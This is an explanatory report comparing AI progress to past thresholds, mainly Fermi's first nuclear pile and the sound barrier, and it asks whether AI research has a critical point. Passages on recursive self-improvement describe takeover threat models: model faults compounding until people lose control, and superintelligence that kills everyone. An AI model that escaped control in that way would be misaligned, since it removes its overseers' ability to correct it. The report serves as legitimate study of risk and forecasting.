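# Comparing AI breakthroughs to past technological thresholds: nuclear chain reactions, supersonic flight and what they say about uncertainty

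## What a comparison with a past threshold claims

People who write about artificial intelligence often use threshold analogies to explain its progress and how little anyone knows about what comes next. A threshold analogy compares AI progress to a past case in which a small further step in a technology brought a large change. The usual examples are the first nuclear chain reaction, the first powered flight and the first supersonic flight.

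*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, compares AI to nuclear physics in 1933. Its introduction recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" that year, and that Leo Szilard sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction the next day. It says, "Today, AI is at a similar stage." This may mean only that an idea experts once dismissed has started to look real, which is how the paper goes on to explain it. It may also suggest that AI is about as far from its decisive event as physics was in 1933, but nothing in the passage supports that stronger reading.

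In such a comparison, the past event is the source case and AI is the target case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out the form of the argument. The source and the target resemble each other in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and the degree of support varies greatly. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water as it runs through a system of pipes, because similar equations govern both. Thomas Reid made a much weaker argument in 1785. He reasoned that other planets might have inhabitants because they too orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons, but he had no evidence that any of these things produces life.

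A causal or mathematical link inside the source separates the two cases. The equations connect the flow of water to the quantity the engineer wants, while having a moon may have nothing to do with having inhabitants. Likewise, if somebody infers a threshold in AI research from one in nuclear physics, the features the two fields share should be the ones that produced the threshold in physics.

John Maynard Keynes's terms help with the check. He called the known similarities the positive analogy, the known differences the negative analogy, and whatever nobody has yet established about the target the neutral analogy. When AI research is compared to a chain reaction, part of the positive analogy is that both feed on their own output. Neutrons from one fission cause further fissions, and AI systems help to write the software for the next AI systems. Part of the negative analogy is that each new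 advance in AI takes more work to find than the last, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, whereas one uranium-235 nucleus splits about as readily as the next. Whether AI research has a sharp point at which it begins to sustain itself is part of the neutral analogy, and it is what people hope to learn from the comparison.

Psychology gives another reason to be careful with such comparisons. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), a survey of research on how people reason by comparison, describes an experiment in which participants had to build a persuasive analogy for a new situation. Each situation matched the plot of a well-known film they had seen. 70% of participants drew on the film when the surface details also matched, but 30% did when only the underlying structure matched. The early nuclear age and present-day AI share many surface features, including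 rival states, huge budgets and scientists who publicly worry about their own work. These similarities may be much of the reason the comparison comes to mind so easily, but they have no bearing on whether AI has a threshold.

### Good's argument and the basic terms

Most threshold analogies about AI concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. In this broad sense, the process has already begun. Some writers use the term more narrowly. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The company wrote of this narrower sense in mid-2026, "We are not there yet", and added that the outcome is not inevitable.

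The classic argument about where the process leads comes from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, believed that human survival depended on building the machine early.

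The argument has a gap between "could design even better machines" and "explosion". A machine that improves on its designers starts a series of improvements, but the series speeds up only if each generation gets better at finding improvements faster than improvements get harder to find. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this condition explicit: progress accelerates if doubling research effort more than doubles the output. If the output less than doubles, automation brings an initial burst and then a slowdown. Training time also limits the pace. Forethought estimates that a new leading model takes roughly three months to train, so even a strong feedback loop cannot complete a cycle within hours.

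Good also set the threshold high, at a machine that outperforms every human at every intellectual task. People now set it lower, because a system that could do the work of AI researchers and little else might be enough for AI to start improving itself. The term "intelligence explosion" now means very fast AI progress driven by recursive self-improvement, whatever kind of system sets it off.

Superintelligence is a possible end product of recursive self-improvement, and definitions differ in how capable the AI must be. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase, "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Hendrycks and colleagues define it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". In this report, superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Somebody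 can believe in recursive self-improvement without expecting superintelligence if they think the easy improvements will run out first.

### Explaining, estimating and arguing for a policy

People put analogies to quite different uses, and a comparison that works for one may be useless for another.

One use of such a comparison is to explain how a process might work. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, likens a closed loop of self-improving AI to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, so that the sound loops until it degrades into noise. This makes it easy to see how a system might get worse by feeding on its own output. A nuclear chain reaction also feeds on its own output, but the result is runaway growth. Neither comparison can settle which process AI research resembles. Salvaggio addresses that question with a direct test, in which AI agents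 took on research questions from unpublished human papers and mostly failed to notice when an approach had stopped working.

A comparison can also be used to estimate a probability. Forethought examined whether progress could keep accelerating if AI systems designed better computer chips, which would then run better AI systems. It started from the record of human chip research, where each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings in the computing power a dollar buys. Some of that gain will not carry over, because AI would supply only the thinking part of the effort and because chips are closer to their physical limits than they used to be. Forethought put the probability that this loop alone would sustain acceleration at about 65%, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation, and called the number very rough. The past case serves here as evidence as well as illustration, so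 the estimate would have to change if human chip research is a bad guide to chip research by AI.

An analogy can also be used to support a policy. Hendrycks and colleagues start from mutual assured destruction, in which no nuclear power dares to attack another because the retaliation would be devastating. They propose a counterpart for AI, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which any state that seeks sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Such an argument works only if AI shares the feature that made the old arrangement hold. That is doubtful here, because nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that survive a first attack, while the proposed deterrence relies on data centres that rivals can easily wreck. The new arrangement might still be stable, but the Cold War record is weaker evidence for it than the similar name suggests.

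Writers who argue for policies sometimes choose a historical comparison for its effect on readers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concedes that no historical analogy captures AI perfectly but gives three reasons for relying on nuclear arms control. Two concern the scale of the danger and the long record of agreements between hostile powers. The third is that people in AI already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence, which makes the paper easier to follow but adds no evidence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such work, takes a more generous view. According to the review, nuclear history is useful for identifying mistakes to avoid and for getting a hearing for bold proposals, such as an international monopoly over key resources. It is also useful to find out why a successful nuclear policy would fail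 for AI.

### The four questions

A threshold analogy usually carries several claims at once. Four questions pull them apart:

1. Is there a threshold?
2. How near is it?
3. What lies past it?
4. What could people learn before crossing it?

A comparison with a past threshold may help answer one question about AI but not another. The nuclear chain reaction is useful for asking whether AI could have a threshold, because it shows clearly how a process that feeds on its own output can go from dying out to growing after one small addition. But it doesn't help us judge how near that threshold is, because the measurements physicists took while building the first pile in Chicago can't be used to estimate anything about an AI laboratory.

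Writers who prefer the comparison with supersonic flight tend to care most about what happens after the threshold is crossed, and they expect a solvable engineering problem. They may therefore agree with writers who prefer the nuclear comparison that a threshold exists, but disagree with them about nearly everything that matters for policy.

When people use the word "threshold" loosely, it is unclear whether any threshold exists. After ten days of striking results in mathematics and physics in November 2026, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) said that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", while acknowledging in the same sentence that human researchers still set the agenda. The sentence correctly conveys that a great deal has changed, but because it doesn't identify the threshold, nobody could check the claim the way a physicist checks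 whether a reaction sustains itself.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Before a threshold, people can be unsure whether a thing is possible, when it will come, or how it will behave once it exists. An engineer may know how a bridge will carry its load without knowing when the city will pay for it. All three kinds of uncertainty are present with AI, and people often confuse them.

Recursive self-improvement in the narrow sense, in which AI systems build their successors unaided, shows the difference. Whether this is possible is still disputed. Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can give a model the judgement to choose which research problems are worth working on. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. His estimate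 combines a judgement about whether this is possible with one about when it would happen, and doesn't cover what the successor would be like.

Anthropic is even more uncertain about how AI systems would behave. It can imagine models discovering new ways to keep AI systems acting as people intend. It can also imagine the rare faults of present models compounding as each model builds the next, until people lose control. Faster progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, would be a reason to expect either outcome sooner, but would be little evidence of which one to expect.

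People may be uncertain about how near a threshold is and about how a technology will behave past it. A further question is whether they can reduce either uncertainty while there is still time to act on what they learn. Not knowing the consequences is much more dangerous when the threshold is close, because a distant one leaves years for study.

### Why some think a threshold is near

By late November 2026, AI systems had helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unsolved for 167 years, and Claude had been writing most of Anthropic's new code since at least the spring. The main reason to think a threshold is near comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside evaluation that estimated the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before and tentatively credited AI assistance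 with about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company meets when progress runs at twice its earlier sustained pace and AI is plausibly the cause. In a filing for its stock-market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the same evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed it. The company chose the factor of two, whereas physics fixes the point at which a nuclear pile starts to sustain its reaction. A doubling in the speed of AI research does not by itself show that AI research has such a point.

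## The view that AI may reach a critical point, like a nuclear pile

People who think AI research has a critical point often compare it to a nuclear pile, the early name for a reactor. The comparison is older than the term "artificial intelligence". Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, likened an idea put into a machine to a neutron entering a pile that is too small to sustain a reaction. The neutron causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance would grow until it destroyed the pile. Turing asked whether anything similar happens in minds, and whether it could happen in machines.

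Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the comparison in an argument about danger. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), he wrote that an AI could suddenly become far more intelligent when it passed "some threshold of criticality". He thought sharp jumps were the most likely outcome, though he had no confirmed theory to calculate from and declined to give narrow confidence intervals. He also thought people should prepare for jumps in any case, because they could still change their plans if AI improved gradually, whereas people who planned for gradual improvement could face a catastrophe if a jump came.

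### Why a small change in k matters so much

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the split releases two or three new neutrons. Some escape from the pile, some enter atoms that absorb them without splitting, and the rest split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes.

After n generations, the activity in the pile is kⁿ times what it was at the start. If k is 0.99, about 0.00004 of the original activity is left after 1,000 generations. If k is 1.01, the activity has grown about 21,000 times. A 2% difference in k therefore makes one pile nearly 500 million times as active as the other. When k is exactly 1, each fission causes one more on average and the activity holds steady, which physicists call criticality. Each fission releases about the same energy whether the pile is above or below this point.

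A bigger pile has a higher k because it has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes. Purer materials also raise k. When experiments with uranium and graphite began in July 1941, nobody knew whether any arrangement could push k above 1, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982). By late 1942 physicists knew that some could. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, gives a k of 1.07 for an infinite lattice of graphite and uranium metal, and 1.03 to 1.04 for lattices that used uranium oxide. Physicists still had to find out how large a real pile needed to be.

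### How Fermi's team saw the threshold coming

Physicists can tell how near a pile is to criticality while it is still safely below. Uranium spontaneously emits a few neutrons, and each can start a chain of fissions that soon dies out. One neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after that, and so on, so the chains get longer as k rises. The sum 1 + k + k² + … equals 1/(1−k), which means the pile multiplies the spontaneous neutrons by 10 when k is 0.9, by 100 when k is 0.99 and by 1,000 when k is 0.999. As k nears 1, the neutron count grows without limit and its reciprocal approaches zero. Physicists can therefore plot the reciprocal and extend the line to zero to predict where the pile will become critical.

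Enrico Fermi's team drew such a graph in Chicago in late 1942, as they stacked graphite and uranium layer by layer. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, describes the method. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and the next morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. The count would have risen to some extent just because the pile was growing. Fermi knew that if an endless version of the lattice had a k of exactly 1, the count would rise with the square of the pile's effective radius. He therefore divided the square of the radius by the count. A constant result would have meant that no number of extra layers could make the pile critical. Instead it fell steadily:

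| Layer | Count per minute | Radius squared ÷ count |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

The curve through the last column reaches zero at about layer 56, and the team stopped after layer 57. A straight line through the first two rows reaches zero at layer 49, so an early forecast would have put the critical point too soon, which is the safer error. The raw count was a much poorer guide. It nearly tripled between layers 51 and 54, but someone watching only that number would have had little idea when the pile would go critical.

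From the measurements, Fermi also concluded that earlier experiments had understated k by about 0.003 or 0.004. Smyth reports that the pile reached critical size at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. A team that trusted those estimates and skipped the counting would have built well past critical size without knowing it. Fermi's team had also put strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into the pile long before it neared critical size, and took them out once a day to check their progress. Any one strip was enough to keep the finished pile below criticality.

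### Delayed neutrons and the first run

The team could tell from the counts where k would pass 1, and delayed neutrons then let them cross that point slowly. Nearly all the neutrons from a fission, called prompt neutrons, come out almost at once. About 0.65% are delayed, typically by some seconds, and come out as the fragments of the split nucleus decay.

Fermi gives k as about 1.0006 for the finished pile with all the cadmium out. At that value, activity doubles in about 1,150 generations. If every neutron were prompt and each generation lasted a thousandth of a second, this would take little more than a second. But the prompt neutrons alone had a k of only about 0.994, so the reaction could not keep going without waiting for the delayed neutrons, and each doubling took a minute or more.

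This protection ends at a k of about 1.0065, called prompt criticality, where the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction alone. Beyond that point, according to *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, an early Los Alamos report, the number of neutrons doubles in a small fraction of a second. No one could push in a control rod that quickly. But when k was only just above 1, Fermi found that an operator could easily hold the power steady by moving a rod a centimetre or two every so often.

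This margin comes from the way uranium happens to split, and nobody designed it. AI research may have a similar margin in the steps that nobody can hurry, such as a training run that takes months or a decision that has to wait for a person. If a company automated the last slow step, its research might speed up abruptly even though its models had become only slightly more capable. This is a conjecture, but it is a reason to track which steps are still slow as well as how good the models are.

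Chicago Pile-1 first ran on 2 December 1942, in a squash court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. It had no radiation shielding or cooling system, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*. The physicist George Weil pulled the last cadmium rod out in stages. After each stage the activity rose and levelled off, as it should below criticality, and Fermi correctly predicted each movement of the instruments. In the afternoon he asked Weil to pull the rod out another foot and said that this time the activity would keep climbing. It did, and the power reached about half a watt before a rod went back in and stopped the reaction.

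Sources disagree about how long the run lasted. The usual figure is 28 minutes. It appears in both histories from the U.S. Department of Energy, which put the end of the run at 3:53 p.m. However, a footnote in the 1982 history moves the official start from 3:25 to 3:36, which would shorten the run to 17 minutes. Argonne National Laboratory's *Atoms forge a Scientific Revolution* treats the 28 minutes as the time it took to reach a self-sustaining reaction, and Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) says that the pile was critical for 4.5 minutes.

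The rate of growth is uncertain too. In popular accounts, the activity doubled every two minutes. Fermi wrote that it doubled about every minute with the cadmium fully out, and that the "relaxation time" was about two minutes. Physicists normally use that term for the time a quantity takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7, but Smyth explained it as the doubling time, which may be how the two-minute figure arose. The rod also may not have been all the way out that day, in which case growth would have been slower. Small changes in these numbers make a large difference to the total growth. Doubling every two minutes for 28 minutes multiplies the activity by about 16,000, while doubling every minute for 17 minutes multiplies it by about 131,000. At any of these rates, growth was slow enough for people to follow and stop.

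### From uranium to minds

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares set out a newer version of the argument in 2025, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they answer "Probably." They begin with METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, which has grown along a fairly smooth exponential curve. They argue that this smoothness, which some people find reassuring, doesn't rule out a drastic change in results, because k also moves smoothly from just below 1 to just above it as a pile grows, with completely different results on either side.

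Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans with chimpanzees as evidence that intelligence has thresholds. The two brains have much the same parts, and humans have no extra engineering component that would explain why they can reach the moon. The main difference in gross anatomy is that a human brain is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew and improved in small steps, yet an enormous gap in ability opened quickly by evolutionary standards. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the same can probably happen with AI.

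This is fair evidence that small changes in a brain can have huge effects, but it is only one case. Yudkowsky admitted this in the blog post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), where he also noted how different natural selection is from human thought. The post distinguishes cascades from cycles. In a cascade, one improvement leads to a different one, as farming led to trade, then to records of debt and then to writing. In a cycle, the same thing happens repeatedly, as in a pile. Yudkowsky explained the human case as a cascade, so it can show that improvements sometimes come in a rush, but not that intelligence has a multiplication factor with a critical value.

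It is also unclear which change set humans apart from chimpanzees. If it was the ability to communicate, much of the gap comes from knowledge that people have built up and passed on over thousands of years. AI models learn from that knowledge from the start, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI. If it was brain size, AI has already been through several similar increases. They point out that the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, grew about a thousandfold in four years, from 1.5 billion in GPT-2 to an unofficially estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. This is equivalent to about five fourfold increases. The models became far more useful, but no single increase opened a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans. A parameter may contribute much less than the corresponding part of a brain, so this doesn't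 rule out a threshold further on.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that "we don't know how far AIs are from the thresholds." A model three or four times larger might be enough, or it might take an entirely new design and a decade of research. They suggest that the missing piece might be better long-term memory or the ability to keep learning after training. The threshold might also be the point at which AI systems can build smarter AI systems, since feedback loops often produce thresholds.

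In an online discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky offered a more general reason to expect sudden changes (Yudkowsky and Ngo). He wrote that systems often contain "threshold functions as well as smooth functions", and that people imagine the whole system is smooth only because they don't know what is inside. This is a good reason not to extend a smooth curve with confidence, but a much weaker reason to expect a threshold in any particular place, because someone who doesn't know what is inside a system can't know where its thresholds are.

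Yudkowsky and Soares's main claim does not depend on AI having a critical point. They believe that superintelligence would kill everyone whether it arrived quickly or slowly, as long as AI systems kept getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpassed people. The possibility of a critical point is one of their reasons for urging people to act early. They compare waiting until AI is slightly better than humans at everything to watching early hominids make fire and asking to be woken when they are halfway to the moon.

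*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the same website, draws a separate lesson from the first pile. The pile stood in the middle of a large city and had few of the safety measures a modern regulator would demand. "Disaster was avoided by understanding, not by safety theater," it says. Fermi knew in advance that the process was exponential, and he knew about prompt criticality, so he stopped short of it. The piece argues that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well, and that if scientists can't agree on where the danger begins, that is a reason to worry more.

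The contrast with AI is sound, but this account gives theory too much credit. The estimates of k made before construction were off by about half the margin between criticality and prompt criticality, and the team caught the error through its nightly counts. The team also had more safeguards than the account suggests. The U.S. Department of Energy describes an automatic control rod, an emergency rod on a rope that a physicist stood ready to cut with an axe, and three men waiting to flood the pile with a cadmium solution. The automatic rod dropped in that morning because someone had set its trigger too low. Fermi wrote that an automatic safety device also ended the afternoon's run, although popular accounts say he gave the order to stop it himself.

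Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that Fermi could have been wrong, just as the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb were later wrong about its yield. The US government's official historians called Fermi's experiment a "gamble" because of where it took place. But his team had a theory, a way to check it every day and several means of stopping the reaction. AI developers would need something to measure before they could follow that example.

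### What AI researchers could count

In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that a self-improving AI would not be directly analogous to a heap of uranium, because it would have to find a new improvement each time rather than reuse the same one. He added that someone taking a broad enough view might still ask, "What is the AI's average neutron multiplication factor?" A reader commented that Fermi's model had identified the particular layer at which the pile would go critical, whereas Yudkowsky had shown only that such surprises are possible. Yudkowsky gave no value for the AI's multiplication factor, and measuring it would be the best answer to this objection.

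One way to apply the analogy is to treat human researchers as the steady source of neutrons. Their ideas improve AI systems, which then help to find further improvements, so the total is larger than people would have achieved alone. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before would then be an amplification of 2. Since the amplification is 1/(1−k), k would be 0.5. The assessment's range of 1.1 to 2.9 would put k between about 0.1 and 0.65.

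These values of k are only illustrative. A better tool can double a researcher's output without leading to further improvements, just as a stronger neutron source raises the count in a pile whose k hasn't changed, so we can't infer k from a speed-up alone. Fermi's source was also constant, whereas AI companies keep hiring researchers and buying computers. Fermi could correct for the size of the pile because he knew what count to expect from a lattice with a k of 1. But nobody knows how fast AI research would go with today's staff and budgets but no help from AI, so METR had to estimate it.

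A better measurement would track the chain of improvements directly. Researchers could let AI systems improve a small model without human ideas, and see whether each round of improvement was larger or smaller than the last. They could then repeat the test with each new generation of AI. If the improvements shrank more slowly with each generation, AI might be approaching a critical point, although results from a small model might not hold for a large one.

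Such signs might appear well before the threshold. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had argued in an essay that AI which is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI which is great at it. In the exchange in Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that a pile with a k of 0.999 behaves very differently from one with a k of 1.001. That is true if both run long enough, but a pile at 0.999 already multiplies the neutrons from its source a thousand times. If AI research worked the same way and k rose slowly, each human idea would lead to hundreds of further improvements before the process could continue without people, and that would be hard to miss.

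The amount of warning depends on how far k moves at each step. Fermi's team built its pile one layer at a time, 57 in all, and could stop after any of them. AI developers often take much larger steps. GPT-3, for example, had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. If a single new model took k from 0.5 to above 1, measurements on earlier models might give no useful warning.

### Two different nuclear jumps

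The nuclear comparison can also mislead people by bringing the atomic bomb to mind. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that nuclear history contains two sudden changes. One happens inside a single pile, when a little more material takes it from almost inert to highly reactive. The other happened in weapons between 1940 and 1945, when the best explosive went from less than twice as potent as TNT to 4,500 times as potent. Yudkowsky's argument concerns the pile, but somebody who half remembers it may think of the bomb and conclude that AI is likely to make an equally abrupt leap.

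Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argues that criticality explains very little of the jump in explosive power that came with nuclear weapons. Older explosives also relied on chain reactions, but chemical ones. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy, and no reactions fall in between. Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI.

Bombs need a critical mass, which might explain why nobody built a weak nuclear weapon before a powerful one. Grace argues that progress would have been very fast even without this threshold. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. If nuclear weapons had grown stronger gradually over those years, they would still have made about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

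Yudkowsky can accept all of this, since he never relied on the leap in weapons. But it limits what the comparison with the pile can show. Criticality determines whether a reaction grows, not how much energy each nucleus holds. Similarly, a critical point in AI research would mean that improvements could sustain themselves, but it would not show how capable AI could become before the improvements ran out. Some people object that every such process hits a limit. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the limit may be very high, just as a bullet has a limited speed and still pierces skin. That answers the claim that the existence of a limit makes AI safe, but it doesn't show that the limit is high.

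Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter offers some support for a high limit. In it, he argues that people exaggerate the differences between human minds, and that the range from "village idiot" to Einstein is a small dot on the scale from amoeba to human. If he is right, there is no particular reason to expect an AI's progress to slow as it passes through the human range. But the scale stops at humans, so it gives little idea of how much room there is above them.

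### When the output changes the multiplier

Another important difference between AI research and a pile is what determines the multiplier. In Chicago Pile-1, the graphite, the uranium and the position of the rods determined the multiplier, k, and the number of neutrons had no real effect on it. Fermi could set k to 1.0006 with a rod and watch what happened. But if an AI system improves AI systems, its output includes better researchers, so each round may change the multiplier for the next, and no one could hold it at a chosen value.

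If k depends on how capable the AI is, there may still be a threshold level of capability at which k passes 1. Fire may be a closer comparison, because a fire is kept going by its own heat and still has a threshold. Wood keeps burning after the match is taken away only if it is dry and hot enough.

The contrast with nuclear reactors is also limited, because a nuclear reaction can change its own k. Chicago Pile-1 ran at such low power that it barely warmed up, but in a more powerful reactor, the reaction heats the materials and the heat changes k. Engineers can design a reactor so that k falls as the temperature rises, which makes the reactor partly self-correcting. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the reverse in Chicago, with some unknown effect raising k from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone could put the cadmium back. If AI research resembles either kind of reactor, which one it resembles depends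 on whether AI gets better at finding improvements faster than improvements get harder to find. Economists and AI researchers have tried to model this.

The effect of k also depends on the number of generations. When its activity was doubling every minute, Fermi's pile went through more than 1,000 generations a minute, so a tiny change in k had a large effect. If each generation of AI takes about three months to train, as Forethought estimates, there would be 40 generations in ten years. Activity would then reach about 1.5 times its starting level with a k of 1.01, or fall to about two thirds of it with a k of 0.99. If AI crossed the critical point so narrowly, the change would be hard to notice for years. An explosion in that time would require a k well above 1 or a much shorter cycle. The cycle might shorten, because AI systems can improve software and the design of experiments without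 waiting for a new model.

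## The view that feared barriers give way, like the sound barrier

In the 1940s, much of the public thought no aircraft could fly faster than sound. The American test pilot Chuck Yeager did so on 14 October 1947 in a rocket plane, the Bell X-1, and his flight became a stock example of a feared limit that good engineering overcame. Applied to AI, the example suggests that the obstacles people see ahead will be overcome too.

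Few prominent works on AI make this comparison. The blogger olivkoch, in *AI has crossed the Rubicon*, likens the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 to Yeager's flight and ends, "We are in 2024, and we just broke the sound barrier!" The broader view that feared barriers give way is much more common. The subtitle of Clark's *Import AI 473* (2026) mocks predictions that AI progress will stall: "Is the wall AI is hitting in the room with us right now?" Some people who dread the outcome of AI progress also hold this view. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that "the field is good at overcoming obstacles."

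### What engineers knew before 1947

The olivkoch essay repeats a common but mostly wrong belief that nobody knew whether supersonic flight was possible before Yeager did it. The phrase "sound barrier" began as a misunderstanding, according to Anderson's *Research in Supersonic Flight and the Breaking of the Sound Barrier*, a history published by NASA. In 1935 the British aerodynamicist W. F. Hilton showed a journalist a graph of drag and said that a wing's resistance "shoots up like a barrier" near the speed of sound. The next morning's newspapers wrote of "the sound barrier", and many readers concluded that no aircraft could pass it.

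Most engineers knew that the sound barrier was not a literal barrier. Wolko, an engineer who worked on the Bell X-2, a later supersonic plane, told Smithsonian Magazine, "There never was a sound barrier." But engineers were unsure how far drag would rise and whether any engine could overcome it.

Objects had long been travelling faster than sound. The physicist Ernst Mach published a photograph of the shock waves around a supersonic bullet in 1887. The Mach number, which is speed divided by the local speed of sound, is named after him. The tips of some aircraft propellers passed Mach 1 during the First World War, and Germany's V-2 rockets did so in the 1940s without breaking up. According to ETHW's *Inception of the Experimental Research Airplane Program*, engineers in 1943 still wanted to know whether a piloted supersonic aircraft would hold together, whether any engine was powerful enough,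 and whether the pilot could control the aircraft.

Control was in doubt because air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so some of it reaches the speed of sound before the aircraft does. In 1918 two US Army engineers, Frank Caldwell and Elisha Fales, tested wing sections in a fast wind tunnel and found that above a "critical speed" lift fell and drag rose sharply. Thinner sections could go faster before this happened. In 1934 John Stack and Eastman Jacobs of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, photographed the cause. A shock wave on top of the wing was making the airflow separate from the surface. Their laboratory's leading theorist dismissed the shock wave as an optical illusion, because the air in the tunnel was moving slower than sound.

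Pilots experienced the same effect in fast dives. In Lockheed's P-38 fighter, the controls would suddenly feel locked and the dive would steepen. Anderson explains that the wing lost lift, so it no longer pushed the air behind it down as strongly. The tail then met that air at a different angle and produced more lift, which tipped the nose further down. In November 1941, the test pilot Ralph Virden could not pull out of such a dive and died in the crash.

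Lockheed's wind tunnel could not match the speed of its own fighter in a dive, so nobody at the company knew how strong the forces were or exactly where they acted. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Mach 1*, Virden's aircraft had devices on the tail meant to help a pilot pull out. They worked too well, and the force of the recovery tore the tail off. The aircraft's designers had added these devices before they understood the problem. Stack later diagnosed it correctly and solved it with a small flap under the wing that kept up its lift.

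The well-known British pilot Geoffrey de Havilland Jr. died in September 1946 when his experimental tailless jet, the DH 108, broke up over the Thames Estuary during a high-speed test flight. By then engineers had reliable data for speeds below about Mach 0.85 and well above Mach 1, but not for speeds in between. Wind tunnels could not supply the missing data because the flow around a model broke down as the airspeed neared the speed of sound. NACA engineers instead dropped test wings from a bomber, fired them on rockets, and mounted small ones on the wing of a diving fighter, where the airflow was already supersonic.

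### The infinity in the formula

Part of the fear had a mathematical source. At low speeds, designers could treat air as if its density never changed. In the 1920s Ludwig Prandtl in Germany and Hermann Glauert in Britain each derived a correction for higher speeds, which multiplies a wing's low-speed lift by 1/√(1−M²):

| Mach number | Prandtl-Glauert factor |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 |
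| 0.9 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 |
| 1 | infinite |

Someone who took the last row literally would expect unlimited pressures at Mach 1, and therefore forces that no aircraft could overcome.

The infinity came from a simplification. Prandtl and Glauert assumed a thin wing that disturbs the air only slightly. In their equation, the term for how the disturbance changes along the direction of flight is multiplied by 1−M². The full equation has another term, which depends on the disturbance multiplied by itself. They left it out because it is tiny at low speeds. But as M approaches 1, the factor 1−M² approaches zero, so the omitted term becomes important, and including it removes the infinity.

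By 1933, Stack had tested the formula against measurements and concluded that it was accurate enough only below the speed at which the flow breaks down. Engineers therefore knew, 14 years before anyone flew at Mach 1, that its prediction for that speed was worthless. They also had a theory for supersonic speeds, which Jakob Ackeret developed in the 1920s. Its factor, 1/√(M²−1), is also infinite at Mach 1 but falls to 1.51 at Mach 1.2 and 0.58 at Mach 2. Together, the two formulas suggest a peak at Mach 1 rather than a wall, and later flights confirmed this. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the drag coefficient, which measures the drag of a shape after allowing for its size and speed, is higher near Mach 1 than once the whole flow is supersonic.

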